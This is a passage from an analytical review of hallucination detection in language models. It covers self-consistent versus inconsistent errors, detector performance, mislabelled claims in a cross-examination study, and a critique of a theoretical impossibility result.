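*r*₁ ≡ *r*₂ ≡ … ≡ *r*ₖ ≡ *r*₀

where ≡ means "has the same meaning as", the error is self-consistent. If even one answer differs in meaning, the error is inconsistent.

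The researchers used 15 repetitions and two sets of questions, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. A language model marked each first answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers checked 300 answers by hand and disagreed with one of the model's marks. They treated two answers as having the same meaning if each implied the other.

Whether an error counts as self-consistent or inconsistent depends partly on chance. If a model gives the same false answer 95% of the time, all 15 repetitions will match in only 46% of cases. Some errors that count as inconsistent are therefore nearly as stable as the self-consistent ones. The temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was a moderate 0.5. A higher temperature would probably have made some of the self-consistent errors inconsistent.

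Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. These models are from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

If inconsistent errors decline faster than self-consistent ones as models improve, cross-examination will catch a smaller share of errors. In a hypothetical example, a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each. An examiner that catches 80% of the inconsistent errors and 30% of the self-consistent ones in both models would have a recall of 67.5% on the small model and 55% on the larger one.

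### How detectors fare on them

Tan and colleagues built separate test sets with equal numbers of each kind of error, along with true answers, to compare how hard the two kinds are to detect. The table gives the AUC for ranking false answers above true ones, averaged over four models and both question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
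| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier of internal activations, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of internal activations, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same classifier combined with one for a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, went from one of the best detectors to slightly worse than guessing. This was almost inevitable because Tan and colleagues selected errors for which the repeated answers did not vary. Some of the true answers did vary, so they scored as less certain than the errors.

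The classifiers also lost 0.10 to 0.14, which is better evidence that self-consistent errors are harder to detect, because the classifiers don't compare repeated answers. In a model's activations, self-consistent errors are apparently harder to tell apart from known facts than guesses are.

Asking the model about its own answer still gave some information, with an AUC of 0.66. Of these detectors, this one is closest to cross-examination, but it uses only a single question about the answer. Tan and colleagues did not ask about related facts, so their results set no limit on how many self-consistent errors a full examination could catch.

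They do suggest that asking for the same fact again, even in other words, will often get the same answer, as it did with the octahedron. Questions about other facts are more likely to expose the error, if the model has those facts right. The model gave the wrong number of vertices but the correct numbers of faces and edges, which were enough to refute it.

It is an open question what related claims a model makes alongside a typical self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues suggest that some of these errors come from common misconceptions in the training text and others from biases acquired in later training. A widespread misconception may come with false details that support it, which would leave an examiner fewer true facts to use.

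Another model often doesn't share the error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. On the other 90.4%, Llama may have answered correctly, given varying answers, or given a different wrong one. These figures come from a single pair of models, and Llama was five times as large as Qwen. Still, a model that questions itself has the same stable errors in both roles, which is the main argument for using a different model as examiner.

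The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. In one test, Tan and colleagues combined a classifier for Qwen2.5-7B, which had written the answers, with one for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, which had only read them. The best combination gave the smaller model's classifier no weight.

### When the later answer is the false one

The examinee gave no wrong answers for 55% of the rejected true claims, so the examiner had no real contradiction to find. In these cases, the examiner must have misread the answers, relied on its own mistaken knowledge, given an unclear verdict that LMvLM counted as a rejection, or rejected a claim that wasn't entirely true.

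In the other 45%, a wrong answer may have led the examiner to reject a true claim. This happened in both printed transcripts of rejected true claims. GPT-3 switched from Manchester United to Sporting CP as Cristiano Ronaldo's new club in one, and from the Statue of Freedom to the Statue of Liberty in the other. Both times, the examiner accepted the later answer.

When the examinee's new answer conflicts with its original claim, there is little reason to trust the new answer more than the claim. Suppose the examiner only asks for the same fact again, and the examinee is right equally often both times. Then it must go from right to wrong exactly as often as from wrong to right. If 100 claims conflict with the new answers and both statements are wrong in 20 cases, the claim is true in 40 of the remaining 80. An examiner that rejects all 100 claims is right about only 60 of them, a precision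 of 60%.

In 2023, 70% to 85% of the claims rejected after a single examination were false. Either both statements were wrong in many of the conflicts, or the examiners had better evidence than a change in the model's answer.

An examiner can get better evidence by questioning the new answer as closely as the claim. In the Ronaldo examination, the examiner asked for proof, and the examinee made some up. The examiner could instead have asked which club Ronaldo played for before the transfer. If the examinee had named Sporting again, it would have contradicted its new answer, since a player can't join the club he is leaving.

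### Partly true claims

Sometimes the verdict is sound but the label is doubtful. ChatGPT claimed that "I'm in the Mood for Dancing", a 1979 single by the Irish group the Nolan Sisters, "was written by Irish songwriter and musician, Ben Findon". This sentence makes several claims, and the examinee's later answers affect them differently.

| Part of the claim | Later answer | Bearing on it |
|---|---|---|
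| Findon wrote the song | He is one of its writers | Supports it |
| Nobody else wrote it (implied) | Mike Myers and Robert Puzey are also writers | **Contradicts it** |
| Findon is Irish | He is British | Probably contradicts it |
| Findon is a musician | Not asked | None |

The song's credits list all three writers. The examinee changed "writer" to "co-writer" when the examiner asked for sources, and the examiner's only follow-up question used the new word. The examiner's verdict mentions the co-writers but not the nationality, although "Irish" may be the clearer mistake. The examinee may have applied the group's nationality to the songwriter.

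Cohen and colleagues classed this claim as correct in the preprint but as false in the December version, so the same rejection counts first as a mistake and then as a success. Relabelling one claim should have changed ChatGPT's scores by a few tenths of a point, but the scores for the vote are identical in both versions. One of the two descriptions probably doesn't match the label used to calculate the scores.

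The labelling program explains the preprint's description. It searched only for the expected answer, presumably "Ben Findon", so it would not have checked the extra details. The labels are also inconsistent, because the December version still treats the claim about Lee Daniels as correct even though *Precious* had other producers.

A few such labels can noticeably change the measured precision. On LAMA, ChatGPT's vote rejected about 167 claims, of which 22 were labeled true. If five of those 22 were partly false, like the one about Findon, the precision would be 90% instead of 87%. Relabeling partly false claims that the examiner accepted would lower recall, because they would count as missed errors.

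Partly true claims are also harder to examine. GPT-3, when prompted to write false claims, wrote that the Hispaniolan lizard cuckoo belongs to the cuckoo family and lives in the Dominican Republic and Honduras. Only Honduras is wrong; it should be Haiti. Most questions about this claim would get answers that support it, so an examiner that judged by the overall impression would accept it.

Vague words cause similar problems. "Irish" may refer to birth, citizenship or family, and a person can be both Irish and British. "Written by" may or may not rule out co-authors. An examiner that interprets such words strictly will reject claims that most readers would accept, while a lenient one will miss real errors.

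One of the simpler transcripts shows a way to deal with this. GPT-3 correctly claimed that Asmara is the capital of Eritrea. The examiner asked which city the government records as the capital, then checked that it was the only one by asking whether the government recognises any others. A program could also split the Findon claim into three before the examination: that he helped write the song, that he wrote it alone, and that he is Irish. The examiner could then judge each claim separately, which would take roughly three times as much computation.

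### What the impossibility result rules out

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that a detector that learns only from true statements can't, in most cases, reliably determine whether a model hallucinates. The proof uses an abstract setting from learning theory:

- A "world" is a set of true statements. The detector has a list of possible worlds but doesn't know which is the real one.
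- The model under test is the set of all statements it can produce. It hallucinates if any of them is false in the real world.
- An adversary shows the detector the true statements one at a time, in any order and with repeats, and must eventually show each of them.
- After every statement, the detector answers whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its answers are right.

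The detector may use unlimited time and computing power. It may also check whether a statement belongs to a possible world and whether the model can produce it.

A variant of a standard example from learning theory shows why it can still fail. All statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world *n*, only the first *n* statements are true, and in one additional world, every statement is true. The model under test can produce every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the additional one.

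The adversary shows statement 1 repeatedly. If this is world 1, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually report this. The adversary then shows statement 2 until the detector again reports that the model hallucinates, does the same with statement 3, and so on forever. It eventually shows every statement, so the real world is the one where the model never hallucinates, and the detector has given the wrong answer infinitely often.

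(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. They write that no detector exists for it, but this is a mistake. The smallest number that the adversary shows will eventually identify the world, which makes detection possible.)

Their first theorem is that detection is possible exactly when the detector could work out the real world from the true statements alone. One direction is simple, because a detector that knows the real world can look through the model's statements for a false one.

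The argument for the other direction uses a working detector to find the real world. It treats each possible world as a model's output. A world that lacks one of the statements shown so far can't be the real one. A world that contains the real one plus extra statements would count as a hallucinating model, so the detector eventually rules it out. The first world on the list to survive both tests is the real one. Earlier work had shown that few collections of worlds allow such identification.

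By the second theorem, detection becomes possible when the adversary shows every possible statement, each labelled true or false. The detector then only has to check whether the model can produce any statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates, such a statement eventually appears; otherwise, none does. In the numbered example, if the real world is world 5, statement 6 will appear labelled "false" and reveal the hallucination.

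Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, which shows a model what is wrong as well as right. The results on self-consistent errors fit that view, since classifiers trained on labelled true and false answers did better than methods without such training. But the theorem assumes a detector that eventually sees every falsehood, so it doesn't show how much a few thousand labels will help.

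### Does it apply to cross-examination?

The impossibility result has little direct bearing on LMvLM, which judges one claim at a time. In the theorem, a model hallucinates if any of its possible outputs contains a false statement. Every current chatbot meets that definition, but knowing this doesn't help determine whether a particular claim is true, such as the claim that Augustus had a beard.

The theorem also requires the detector to eventually stop making mistakes, whatever is true in the world and whatever the model, so it doesn't rule out an examiner that catches three-quarters of false claims. Neither theorem describes how an examiner is actually trained. Its training text mixes true statements with falsehoods, usually without labels, and a chat model has normally also had feedback on bad answers.

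Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications make the negative result stronger, because a task that is impossible under ideal conditions should be even harder in practice. This is fair for the assumptions of unlimited computing power and error-free examples, which make the detector's task easier. It doesn't hold for the requirement that the detector judge a model's entire output perfectly, which makes the task harder than an examiner's.

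The result also requires that true statements not reveal which others are false. Suppose every statement has a negation and each world contains exactly one of each pair. Then each true statement the adversary shows identifies its negation as false. The detector therefore gets all the labelled falsehoods of the second theorem without anyone labelling them, and detection becomes possible for every list of such worlds.

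Cross-examination makes the same inference from a statement to what it rules out. For example, if no portrait shows Augustus with a beard, he probably didn't have one. But the adversary in the theorem shows only true statements, while an examiner gets its statements from the examinee, which may be wrong. If the claim and all the answers could be true together, an examiner that relies only on the answers has no grounds to reject the claim, even if the claim and the answers are all false.
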